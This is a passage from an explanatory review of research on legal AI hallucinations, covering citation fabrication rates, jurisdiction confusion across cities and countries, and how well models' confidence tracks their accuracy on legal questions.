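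The tools did best on questions with false premises, unlike most of the models in the earlier study. When a question assumed an old time limit for certain claims by employees, Lexis+ AI corrected it and cited the amended statute. The scoring helped here too, because for these questions alone, a refusal counted as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources.

The scoring rules also make missing exceptions hard to count. Magesh and colleagues treated a partly correct answer as correct if nothing in it was false. An answer that gave a general rule but left out the exception could therefore be counted as correct, and the study has no separate rate for such omissions.

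### The vendors' promises

Before the study, LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". The companies and the researchers disagreed mainly about what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis meant that its linked citations lead to real documents. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and statutes, while another used it for plausible responses that are completely false.

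Magesh and colleagues replied that by the narrow definition, a tool could link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, and still be free of hallucinations. Lexis+ AI had come close to this when the researchers asked it for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, and it gave them a real but obscure opinion by a different judge. They also mention a 2024 report of the tool citing cases decided in 2025, which would break even the narrow promise.

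The results don't cover a new version that LexisNexis released after the tests. With that release, the company said "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". A working link helps a lawyer who plans to read the case, but it is little help to a tenant who can't tell whether the case supports the answer.

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests to test Westlaw's tool, so the first results included only one of the company's products, Practical Law. The company granted access after those results came out. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the researchers' plain-language summary, appeared on May 23 and added Westlaw's tool a week later. That tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

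### Citations in drafted documents

Liu and colleagues, at Princeton, studied a different task, drafting court documents. They began with real filings that contained fabricated citations and worked backwards to 92 prompts that might have produced those filings. One prompt was a request for an objection, with supporting cases, on behalf of a woman who says she can't afford the court's filing fee. The researchers gave the prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database.

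The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25 percent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with GPT-4o in mid-2024, but GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, fabricated 6.57 percent. The difference in rates between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is too large to attribute to chance.

This may be because newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. Courts had cited the typical case in a GPT-3.5 document more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. A model that cites only landmark cases has more training text about each one, though its citations may be less useful to the person filing.

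Liu and colleagues don't report whether the models could search the web while drafting. They list most of the models under the dated names that OpenAI gives developers, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, which suggests that they ran the models outside the ChatGPT website and perhaps without search. If so, the rates may be too high for someone whose assistant looks cases up. The rates are too low in another respect, because the count includes only citations that don't exist or whose name and number don't match, and leaves out real cases cited for things the court never said.

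The researchers also combined their own list of court filings that contain fabricated citations with one kept by Damien Charlotin. The combined list has more than 1,000 filings. Both the number of filings and the share from people without lawyers have grown each year. These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI, and a fabricated citation is listed only if somebody notices it. Wider use of AI would by itself increase the number of filings on the list. Stanford HAI reported in November 2026 that more than a third of this year's civil suits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use.

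### Retrieval systems in 2026

A newer study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), evaluated answers claim by claim. It tested eight systems that answer legal questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Each combined one of two search methods with one of four models: GPT-4, GPT-5 and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral. The 317 questions covered the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. A claim counted as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it.

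The most reliable system overall paired GPT-5 with a keyword search. On the GDPR, only 1.5 percent of its claims were hallucinated, but its answers averaged about 18 claims each, so 20 percent of them contained at least one hallucinated claim. On the civil code, 8 percent of its answers contained one. With Llama, the worst results were hallucinated claims in 48 percent of answers on the GDPR and 46 percent on the civil code.

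Hallucination rates depended on the search method as well as the model. Replacing keyword search with search that matches passages by meaning raised the share of GPT-5's GDPR answers with a hallucinated claim from 20 to 36 percent. Across all eight systems, most answers with hallucinations contained only one, but even one can be serious if it misstates a deadline.

Das and colleagues also give a stricter rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. This should never be higher than the ordinary rate, since every contradicted claim is also a hallucinated one. Yet for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict rate is 17 percent of answers and the ordinary rate is 8 percent. The two measures may check claims against different texts, such as the retrieved passages and the model answer. Whatever the reason, the gap between the rates doesn't measure how many errors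 were merely unsupported.

A repeat of the test used 142 questions written by a legal expert. GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated a claim in 34 percent of its answers on the civil code, four times its earlier rate. Questions with false premises account for some of the difference. For example, one in the original set asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not. The original set had only 13 false-premise questions, and the system answered all of them without a hallucination. The expert wrote 57, and the system failed on almost a third of them.

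The effect of a questioner's background depended heavily on the model. On civil code questions typical of ordinary citizens, Llama with keyword search gave a hallucinated claim in 80 percent of its answers, compared with 26 percent for questions typical of legal experts. GPT-5 with the same search did better on the citizens' questions, with hallucinated claims in 3 percent of answers, compared with 12 percent for the experts' questions. There were only 35 citizens' questions, so the 3 percent represents a single answer.

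### Software that checks the answers

A second program could in principle check each citation before a user relies on it. Liu and colleagues tested this by planting errors in excerpts from real appeals briefs filed before 2022 and adding some model-written holdings. GPT-5, with legal and web search, found all of the nonexistent cases, 97 percent of the mismatched names, and 84 percent of the false accounts of what a case said. It found only 18 percent of the wrong page references, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

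False alarms were a bigger problem. More than half of the passages that GPT-5 flagged had nothing wrong with them. The test included 129 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find, and GPT-5 flagged 24 percent of these as errors. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, flagged 66 percent. People who check by hand with only a free database can make the same mistake if they assume a missing case was invented. The software also found more than ten citation errors in the human baseline that lawyers had made themselves.

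Demir and Canbaz set an easier task. They gave seven models the full text of a New York Court of Appeals decision and a one-line claim about it, and asked whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't address it. A model had generated the 3,396 claims from 85 decisions. The most accurate model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97 percent of the time.

On average, the seven models labeled 4 percent of the claims that contradicted the decision as supported, but 15 percent of the claims that the decision didn't address. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of the unaddressed claims. The hardest claims to reject mentioned a relevant precedent that the decision never cited. This is a problem for automatic checking, because a checker has to catch invented details that sound right. However, the errors in this test and most of those in the Princeton test were synthetic, so a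 checker may do better or worse on the errors that assistants make in practice.

### Why the rates don't fit on one scale

The error rates for GPT-4 (58 percent), Westlaw (33 percent) and GPT-5.1 (6.57 percent) can't be compared directly to show steady progress. GPT-4's rate is a share of short answers about court cases, Westlaw's is a share of long research answers, and GPT-5.1's is a share of individual citations.

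If a document has ten citations, each with an independent 6.57 percent chance of being fabricated, it has about a 50 percent chance of containing at least one fabricated citation. At GPT-4o's best rate of 1.23 percent, that chance is about 12 percent. Real errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures. Even so, GPT-5.1 could have a lower error rate per citation than Westlaw's tool has per answer and still put errors in a larger share of documents.

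The studies also define errors differently. Liu and colleagues would not count a real case cited for the wrong point as an error, but Magesh and colleagues would call it a hallucination. Das and colleagues count a true claim as hallucinated if the evidence doesn't support it. Dahl and colleagues asked mostly for facts about cases, so we learn little from their study about how well a model applies a rule to someone's situation.

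The fourfold jump on the Luxembourg civil code shows that the choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of model. None of these studies randomly sampled the questions people ask assistants about their own rent or wages, so their rates can't give the chance that a tenant's next answer will be wrong. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool were given the same questions and scored the same way, so the difference between them in spring 2024 is informative.

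All of these figures are also dated. The newest model these studies tested is GPT-5.1, and companies have released several generations of models since. Someone using an assistant in December 2026 probably has a model that none of the studies tested, often with web search on, and its error rate could be much lower.

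## Law that differs from place to place

A tenant in Sydney who tells an assistant exactly where the home is can still get a wrong answer, because the model has poor information about local tenancy law. A tenant who leaves out the location may get another country's rules, because the model defaulted to that country.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, treat a missing jurisdiction and a rule from the wrong jurisdiction as separate tests. When a question leaves out the jurisdiction, they want a system to give limited procedural information and ask for specifics. Another test uses a rule that is true in one legal system but not in another, which can mislead a model even if the user has named the place.

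### The same problems in three cities

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, measured models' knowledge of local law when the question named the place. They took 100 everyday problems from Reddit posts asking for legal advice, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. They rewrote each as a short, neutral scenario ending in a question and removed local terms such as "DMV". They then set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn.

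The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used in their main consumer chatbots in late 2024. Each model had to answer each question, cite the provision behind its answer and summarize that provision. The researchers asked every question ten times and kept the most common reply, which gave them 900 answers to check. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up the cited provisions and compared them with the summaries.

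An error counted as minor if the summary was still right in most essential respects. For example, a Los Angeles answer gave the correct 21-day deadline for returning a deposit but cited subdivision (g) of the statute instead of (h). Anything worse counted as major. For example, a Sydney answer about a defendant who flees before trial cited a section as letting the court issue an arrest warrant, but that section is about offenders who say that the parole authority relied on false information.

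| City | Accurate | Minor error | Major error | No law cited | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 46% | 21% | 24% | 9% | 45% |
| London | 35% | 17% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Sydney | 29% | 15% | 46% | 10% | 61% |

Major errors were almost twice as common in Sydney as in Los Angeles, and in Sydney they outnumbered accurate answers. GPT-4o had the fewest errors overall, but the share of its answers with major errors ranged from 13 percent in Los Angeles to 38 percent in Sydney and 40 percent in London.

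The replies in the "no law cited" column make the error rates look lower than they might otherwise be. The prompt allowed a model to reply that no written law applied, and the researchers did not count this as an error. On the same questions, Gemini gave that reply 75 times in 300 and Claude once. Among answers that cited a law, the error rates were 50 percent for Los Angeles, 61 percent for London and 68 percent for Sydney.

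The models made up a statute in only 0.5 percent of answers. Their other mistakes were citing the wrong section number or misstating what the section said.

The lawyers scored the summary of the law and not the answer itself, so these rates do not measure the share of users who would have received bad guidance. The deposit answer, for example, counts as an error although its deadline was right. The comparison between cities may also favour Los Angeles a little, because many of the Reddit posts were probably American and the problems may fit Californian law better than English or Australian law.

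The researchers asked each question ten times and also found a possible warning sign of errors. The more of the ten replies matched word for word, the less often the most common reply was wrong. The rank correlation between agreement and error was -0.89 for all errors and -0.94 for major ones, where -1 would mean that errors fell at every step as agreement rose. The link was weaker for GPT-4o, at about -0.6. A rank correlation doesn't measure how many errors remain when all ten replies agree, and New York's chatbot gave ten people the same wrong answer about housing vouchers. A developer could still have software repeat a question in the background and treat disagreement as a reason for caution.

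### Do smaller places get worse answers?

A common explanation for these differences is that smaller places produce less text for a model to learn from. Curran and colleagues tentatively suggest this, noting that California has about 39 million people and New South Wales, the Australian state that includes Sydney, has about 8 million.

The paper's best evidence comes from answers that cited two Australian statutes. The Fair Work Act is a federal employment law, and 39 percent of the 33 answers that cited it contained an error. The Residential Tenancies Act applies only in New South Wales, and all 32 answers that cited it contained an error.

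Some of that contrast is due to the subject. Housing answers had more errors than employment answers in all three cities. In Los Angeles, where California's codes cover both subjects, the gap was 12 percentage points. In Sydney it was 37 points. If housing law is harder to summarize, that might account for about a third of the Sydney gap. The rest is consistent with a shortage of text about one state's tenancy law.

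Population explains the other results less well. Australia has fewer people than California, but errors were about as common in employment answers for Sydney (41 percent) as for Los Angeles (43 percent). More of the errors for Sydney were major, however. England has many more people than California, but the answers for London were still worse than those for Los Angeles.

How a place organizes its law may matter too. Across all the questions, the models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. California has most of its family law in a single code, while a London family question might fall under the Children Act 1989, the Child Support Act 1991 or the Matrimonial Causes Act 1973. With more statutes to tell apart, a model has more chances to cite the wrong one. But Sydney had fewer statutes than London and more errors, so the number of statutes doesn't explain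 the order of the cities either. Three cities are too few to separate the explanations, and the researchers did not set out to establish causes.

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares larger and smaller models on multiple-choice questions that apply the law of China, California and Germany to the same facts. In one, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. Under Chinese law the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, while in California the teenager may be able to cancel it. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, got 95 percent of the questions right on Chinese law, 90 percent on Californian law and only 57 percent on German law. GPT-5.6 got at least 98 percent right on each.

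This fits the idea that a model does best on the law that appears most in its training data, and it suggests that the differences shrink in stronger models. However, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how models handle hard questions. The researchers kept a question only if three other language models agreed on its answer and sources, which would have removed many of the questions that are difficult for models.

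*Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tests models on questions about SNAP, the US federal programme that helps low-income families buy food. Rules vary by state, and counties or regions run the programme in ten states. Vals AI thought models might do worse in those ten, where local offices have more say over procedure. In its June 2026 analysis, the median pass rate was 57.9 percent in those states and 59.9 percent in the others. The ten include California, New York and Ohio, so a larger amount of text about them may have offset the extra local variation.

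The experts who worked with Vals AI found that every model struggled with the procedures of particular offices, such as how to replace a lost benefit card or rebook a missed interview. Offices often don't publish these details. When they don't, a model can't learn them from training text or find them through a web search, whatever the size of the state.

### Fifty sets of rules

Differences between American states are in one respect a harder test than differences between countries, because the states use similar legal terms for rules that differ in detail. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) built Housing Statute QA, a set of 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law in more than 50 US jurisdictions. They adapted it from a database of eviction laws that legal researchers had compiled by hand. Each question concerns a particular state or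 territory, so the model doesn't have to guess the place.

| What the model had to work from | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 48% | 59% |
| Statutes found by a search (best result for Llama) | 72% | 70% |
| The statute that the legal researchers had cited | 78% | 75% |

Answering from memory, GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on these questions than the 50% expected from guessing. Retrieval helped a lot, but the search covered only the law of the right state, an advantage that a general web search doesn't have.

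Even when given the correct statute, GPT-4o-mini got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. Some of these errors may have arisen because the researchers split multiple-choice questions into several yes-or-no ones, and the statute cited for the original question may not settle each of them.

Another result suggests that missing information about state law doesn't fully explain the low score from memory. Zheng and colleagues had an older model, GPT-3.5, write out which legal issues and rules a question might involve, without looking anything up. When they gave GPT-4o-mini this text in place of a statute, its score rose from 48 to 69 percent. GPT-4o-mini may have stored more relevant information than it could use when answering immediately. Newer models that reason before answering might therefore do better than the two in the table, which were both small models from 2024.

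Much newer models still confuse states when they answer from memory. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The 153 questions covered three limits for each state and the District of Columbia, and Feng asked each one twice. The models had no web search and did little or no reasoning before they answered. Claude gave the right limit for pregnant women in 59 percent of its answers and GPT in 57 percent. For parents, Claude was right in 21 percent and GPT in 28 percent.

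Some wrong answers matched another state's current limit. GPT gave the limit for infants in New Mexico as 405 percent of the federal poverty level, which is New York's figure. Such a match can be a coincidence, since the 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit. The wrong figure may also be the state's own former limit. Claude answered 41 percent for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's in 2018.

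Claude gave 37 repeated wrong answers that matched another state's figure, and GPT gave 47. Feng did not count an answer as a mix-up if it also matched the state's own earlier figures, another way of reporting the same limit, or common federal figures, which left 10 for Claude and 25 for GPT. If the Oklahoma answer was an old figure, an updated source would correct it, but a model that confuses Oklahoma with Iowa could still do so with current data. Either error could lead an applicant to conclude wrongly that they earn too much.

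Yang and colleagues tested for this kind of confusion by giving models a set of facts and a list of possible conclusions, then asking which conclusion applied in China, which in California and which in Germany. GPT-5.6 had correctly answered 99.6 percent of the questions about a single named place, but it matched all three conclusions in only 43.7 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 86.9 percent.

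Confusion between places may not fully explain GPT-5.6's score. If it had only swapped two countries, it would still have matched the third. But it matched each country correctly only 47 to 51 percent of the time, so it must have had all three wrong in most of the cases it failed. Trouble with the task's format could produce that pattern. When Claude failed, it usually had at least one country right, which is consistent with mixing up two sets of rules.

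### Surveys of all fifty states

Lawyers and officials sometimes need the rule in every state at once, and companies sell AI tools for these fifty-state surveys. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. The correct answers came from a compilation that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months preparing each year.

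Westlaw's survey tool was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 percent, but they tended to make opposite errors. Westlaw's tool found 91 percent of the provisions on the official list, but only half of its "yes" answers were correct. Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the provisions, but 69 percent of its "yes" answers were correct. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food benefits from a person's unemployment payments. Alabama has a statute allowing this, and Alaska doesn't. Westlaw's tool answered yes for both states, citing unrelated sections of Alaska's law, while Lexis+ AI left both states off its list.

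Stanford's research tool STARA did better, with 83 percent. It attaches definitions and cross-references to each section before a model reads it, which addresses a weakness of systems that split statutes into short passages. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA. Westlaw's tool limits a question to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

The official compilation also had gaps. It listed ten states with programmes or laws that let unemployed people start a business while receiving benefits. STARA found nine of those and five others, including Maryland and Vermont. After correcting the compilation for such omissions, Afane and colleagues put STARA's accuracy at 92 percent. They didn't recheck the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so the 83 percent figure is fairer for comparison.

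An earlier report, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, compared ChatGPT and three legal research products with a group of lawyers on 200 questions in July 2025. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Only one of the questions was a fifty-state survey, but the report is sometimes cited as evidence that AI does badly on such surveys. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, for example, attributes the drop to them.

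On that question, one product, Counsel Stack, timed out, and another, Alexi, gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave complete and correct answers but cited too few good sources. ChatGPT was also the only participant that did not score lower on the questions involving several jurisdictions. The report is stronger evidence of problems with certain products than of problems with AI in general.

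### When the question names no country

The questions in all these tests identified the places they were about. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, left the place out to see what models would assume. They wrote 60 short prompts on public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" and "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", in English and Mandarin Chinese. None named a country or used terms that would identify one.

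The study tested the prompts on seven models. Four were American (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). It also varied the system prompt, the instruction a company can give a model before the user's message. One version had no system prompt, another told the model to be a helpful assistant and answer "directly and concisely", and the third told it to give only its "single best response".

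This produced 2,520 answers. An annotator who reads both languages labelled each answer by the country whose rules it used, without seeing which model had written it. A second person independently labelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 125. The table shows the share of each kind of answer for the seven models combined.

| Language and system prompt | US | China | Another single place | Compared several | General |
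|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| English, helpful | 25% | 1% | 1% | 28% | 45% |
| English, one answer only | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Chinese, none | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Chinese, helpful | 1% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 44% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

In English, the models usually did not choose a country unless the system prompt pushed them to. With no system prompt, about seven in ten answers compared several countries or stayed general. When the system prompt asked for a helpful, concise reply, general statements mostly replaced the comparisons, and the share of answers that used US rules barely changed. That share rose to 74.5 percent when the models had to give one answer.

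Questions in Chinese drew answers based on a single country's law much more readily than questions in English. About half the answers used China's rules even with no system prompt, and telling the model to give one answer raised the share only to 53.3 percent. A product that instructs its model to answer decisively would therefore change the answers English speakers get far more than those Chinese speakers get.

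All seven models leaned toward US law in English and toward Chinese law in Chinese, and the developer's home country doesn't explain the pattern. When asked in English for one answer, the Chinese models used US rules 81 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the American models. The American models chose Chinese law for 59 percent of the questions in Chinese.

None of these answers is wrong in itself, because the prompts don't specify a place. An American who is given US rules gets what they wanted. Wang and Suresh measured the risk that a fluent answer applies the rules of a country the user didn't mean. As evidence that this happens in practice, they cite a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI advice that had applied US tax rules to Canadians.

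The study involved no users, so it can't show whether they would notice. Its prompts are brief topic headings, unlike the messages people send when they need help. A real assistant may also have picked up the user's location earlier in the conversation. The labels had no separate category for clarifying questions, so we can't tell from the results how often a model asked which country the user meant.

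It can't establish why the models behaved this way either. English training text may discuss American institutions more than others, and the people who rate answers during training may prefer American examples. The English and Chinese versions of a prompt may differ slightly in meaning. Companies can also add hidden instructions that adjust answers to a region. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so assuming mainland rules was more reasonable than it would be for Chinese text in general.

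Assistants can get some of the details missing from a question by asking follow-up questions. In the food-benefit test by Vals AI, models averaged 28 percent when they had to answer immediately without searching. Web search alone raised the average to 33 percent, while letting models ask follow-up questions raised it to 53 percent. Those questions could cover income and household size as well as location, so only part of the gain can be due to learning the user's location. By October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 77 percent with both web search and follow-up questions.

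### Migrants, remote workers and city rules

Suppose a cook in Los Angeles asks in Chinese about overtime pay, one of the 60 topics in the audit, without mentioning the city. The audit suggests there is about an even chance that the answer will give China's rules. The cook may well notice, because such an answer would probably name Chinese laws and agencies. A Texan who gets California's deposit deadline has no such clue. Confusion between countries could therefore be more common than confusion between states and still mislead fewer people, though none of these studies measured that.

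If the cook mentions Los Angeles, the model no longer has to infer the location, but it still has to get California law right and explain it correctly in Chinese. Curran and colleagues asked only in English, and Wang and Suresh never named a place, so neither result covers this case.

The cook's location doesn't always determine which law applies either. If the next question is about a pension earned in China, Chinese law probably applies, and an assistant that has learned to use the law where the user lives would get the answer wrong.

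Remote workers have this problem within one country. For example, someone might work from home in Pennsylvania for an office in New York. State wage laws usually follow the place where the work is done, so Pennsylvania's minimum wage would usually apply. But New York can tax the same person's pay if they work from home by choice and not because the job requires it. An assistant that asks only which state the person lives in may therefore give the wrong tax rule. Even an assistant that knows both states' laws can make this mistake if it doesn't recognize which state's law governs each question.

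The studies provide very little evidence on whether models can work out which jurisdiction's law applies. Vals AI's questions specified which jurisdictions each product should search, so they did not test this. One question named the wrong jurisdiction by accident, and three of the four AI products, as well as the lawyers, identified the mistake and answered under the correct law. This was only one question, and Vals AI left it out of the scores, but it suggests that a model can sometimes correct a wrong jurisdiction.

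Knowing a user's state isn't always enough, because cities can set their own rules. Los Angeles has a higher minimum wage than California does, so an assistant that asks only for the state and reports California's minimum will give a worker in the city a figure that is too low. Even if the assistant labels the figure as California's, the worker won't learn from the answer that the city has its own minimum.

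Putting the higher authority first doesn't solve this. Taranukhin and Shwartz want systems to rank sources by their legal status when a lower authority conflicts with a controlling one. An assistant that applied this mechanically would choose California's minimum wage over the city's. But the two rules don't conflict, because California lets cities set a higher minimum. In a state that bars cities from setting their own minimum wage, the state figure would be right. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is often not obvious which level of government controls a question, and that the answer can depend on the area of law.

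City law is also hard to obtain in bulk. Peskoff and colleagues collected the codes of 9,239 cities and counties, about 7 million pages, and found no central register of where each code is published. Most codes are on commercial websites designed for reading in a browser, and some of these sites block automated visitors. None of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, a widely used test of legal reasoning, involves a local ordinance, so a model could do well on it even if it got every city's rules wrong. AI companies may have more of this text than researchers do, but they don't say which cities their training data covers.

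Even an assistant with the full text of every ordinance would have to work out which one applies to the worker. Some "Los Angeles" addresses are outside the city limits, where the county sets its own minimum wage. The assistant may need the workplace's street address to give the correct figure.

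## Whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy on law

An assistant that doesn't have the worker's street address could still help by showing doubt about the wage figure, because the worker would then know to check it. Whether doubt is a good sign of error depends partly on what "confidence" means. Researchers use the word for the tone of an answer, for a probability the model states, and for signals that users never see.

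### Tone, stated probability and hidden signals

Tone is how certain a reply's wording sounds to a reader. "Your landlord has 21 days" sounds more certain than "it is often around three weeks, but this varies by state." Researchers measure tone by having people or another model sort replies into those that commit to an answer and those that hedge or decline.

A stated probability is a number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so "90 percent" may not match the probability it assigned to the answer itself.

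Software can detect hidden signals of a model's confidence. If it has access to the word probabilities, it can look up how likely "21" was compared with "30". If not, it can ask the question repeatedly and see whether the answer changes.

A model's tone, its stated confidence and the probabilities it assigns to words can differ for the same answer. Suppose a tenant in Houston asks for the deadline for returning a deposit and the model replies, "Your landlord has 21 days." The tenant sees only this sentence, which expresses no doubt. Asked for a number, the model puts its confidence at 90 percent. But when it wrote "21", it gave that figure a probability of 45 percent and the correct figure, "30", a probability of 40 percent.

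### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

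N is the total number of answers and n_g is the number in group g. The vertical bars mean a gap counts the same whether the model was too confident or not confident enough.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions about deposits in different states, and its stated confidence falls into two groups.

| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 12 | 95% | 9 | 75% | 20 points |
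| Lower confidence | 8 | 65% | 4 | 50% | 15 points |

The ECE is (12/20 × 0.20) + (8/20 × 0.15) = 0.18, so confidence is off by 18 percentage points on average.

The groups matter because opposite errors can cancel out in the overall figures. If the model had got seven of the lower-confidence answers right, it would have been overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. The ECE would rise to 0.21, but overall confidence (83 percent) and accuracy (80 percent) would nearly match. The estimate is also rough because there are so few answers. One more right answer in the smaller group changes its accuracy by 12.5 points.

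A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure that separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation scores 1, and chance scores 0.5. The AUROC for the table is 0.63, treating all answers in a group as equally confident.

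### Asking the same question many times

Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internal probabilities. A typical version has four steps:

1. Software asks the question once with the model always choosing the most probable next word, and keeps that answer.
2. It asks again several times with some randomness in the choice of words. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) used 15 repeats.
3. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "21 days" and "three weeks" count as the same answer.
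4. It measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

Semantic entropy is one measure of the spread in a model's answers to the same question. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers with each meaning. If 8 of 16 answers give 21 days, 4 give 30 and 4 give 14, the entropy is 1.5 bits. If all 16 agree, it is zero. A high value suggests that the answers are guesses.

The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. If its training text leads it to associate Texas with 21 days, all 16 answers will give that figure and the entropy will be zero, as it would be for a correct answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* calls this a self-consistent error. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), which summarizes the earlier results, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but only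 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for self-consistent ones. The 2026 paper also reports that models which reason before answering make more consistent errors, so repeated sampling may catch fewer mistakes as reasoning becomes more common.

On everyday questions about local law, Curran and colleagues found that agreement between replies was a fairly good guide to accuracy. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked models which side should win in 500 disputes from real cases. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed their answer when asked the same question again, even with the randomness setting at zero. These were hard questions with arguments on both sides, so disagreement between replies might reflect a close case as well as a gap in the model's knowledge. A user who asks only once sees one verdict and no sign of this disagreement.

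The result also depends on which part of the answer the software compares. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) describes a question from Taiwan's bar exam that Google's Gemma model answered five times. Gemma chose the correct option every time but never cited the article that governs the question. Its reasoning included 15 citations to other provisions, and most pairs of replies had none in common. Software that compared only the chosen options would have found perfect agreement and missed the strong warning in the citations.

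### Reciting statutes and citing them

Liao also tested directly whether models would say when they didn't know a statute. Liao gave four models the number of a provision in Taiwan's civil law and asked for its full text, telling them to mark any wording they were unsure of and not to guess. Liao used keyword rules to classify each reply as uncertain or confident. In a separate task, Liao described the facts of a case and asked which provision applied, allowing up to three suggestions.

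| Model | Expressed uncertainty when reciting | Named the right provision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 9% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 10% | 42% |

Gemma and GPT-4o-mini named the right provision equally often, but when reciting statutes, Gemma rarely expressed uncertainty and GPT-4o-mini always did. Naming a provision and reciting a statute are different tasks, and Liao didn't check whether the confident recitations were accurate, so these results don't measure calibration. But a model that expresses uncertainty about every statute doesn't help users decide which ones to look up.

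GPT-4o-mini also stopped being cautious when the task changed. Liao asked it to reason through civil-law exam questions and did not request citations, but it cited specific articles in 90 percent of its answers. In about 82 percent, it cited only provisions other than the governing one. Some of those provisions may have been relevant, because the scoring accepted only one governing provision per question.

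This behaviour changed when the prompt included one extra sentence allowing the models to reason without naming an article if they weren't sure of its number. GPT-4o-mini's citation rate fell to 5 percent, while its accuracy on the exam questions barely changed, from 37 to 38 percent. Gemma and Llama responded similarly. Qwen, which had named the right provision far more often, still cited articles in 57 percent of its answers. For three of the four models, precise citations in the original answers were mostly a matter of style, though a reader would reasonably have taken them as a sign that the model had a source.

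### When the right authority is missing

A person who asks an assistant for a case to support an argument may be asking for one that doesn't exist. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what models do when the correct authority is missing from the choices. The questions come from CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case but omits the description of its holding, and the model must pick the right description from five.

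Demir added a sixth option, that none of the other five was correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

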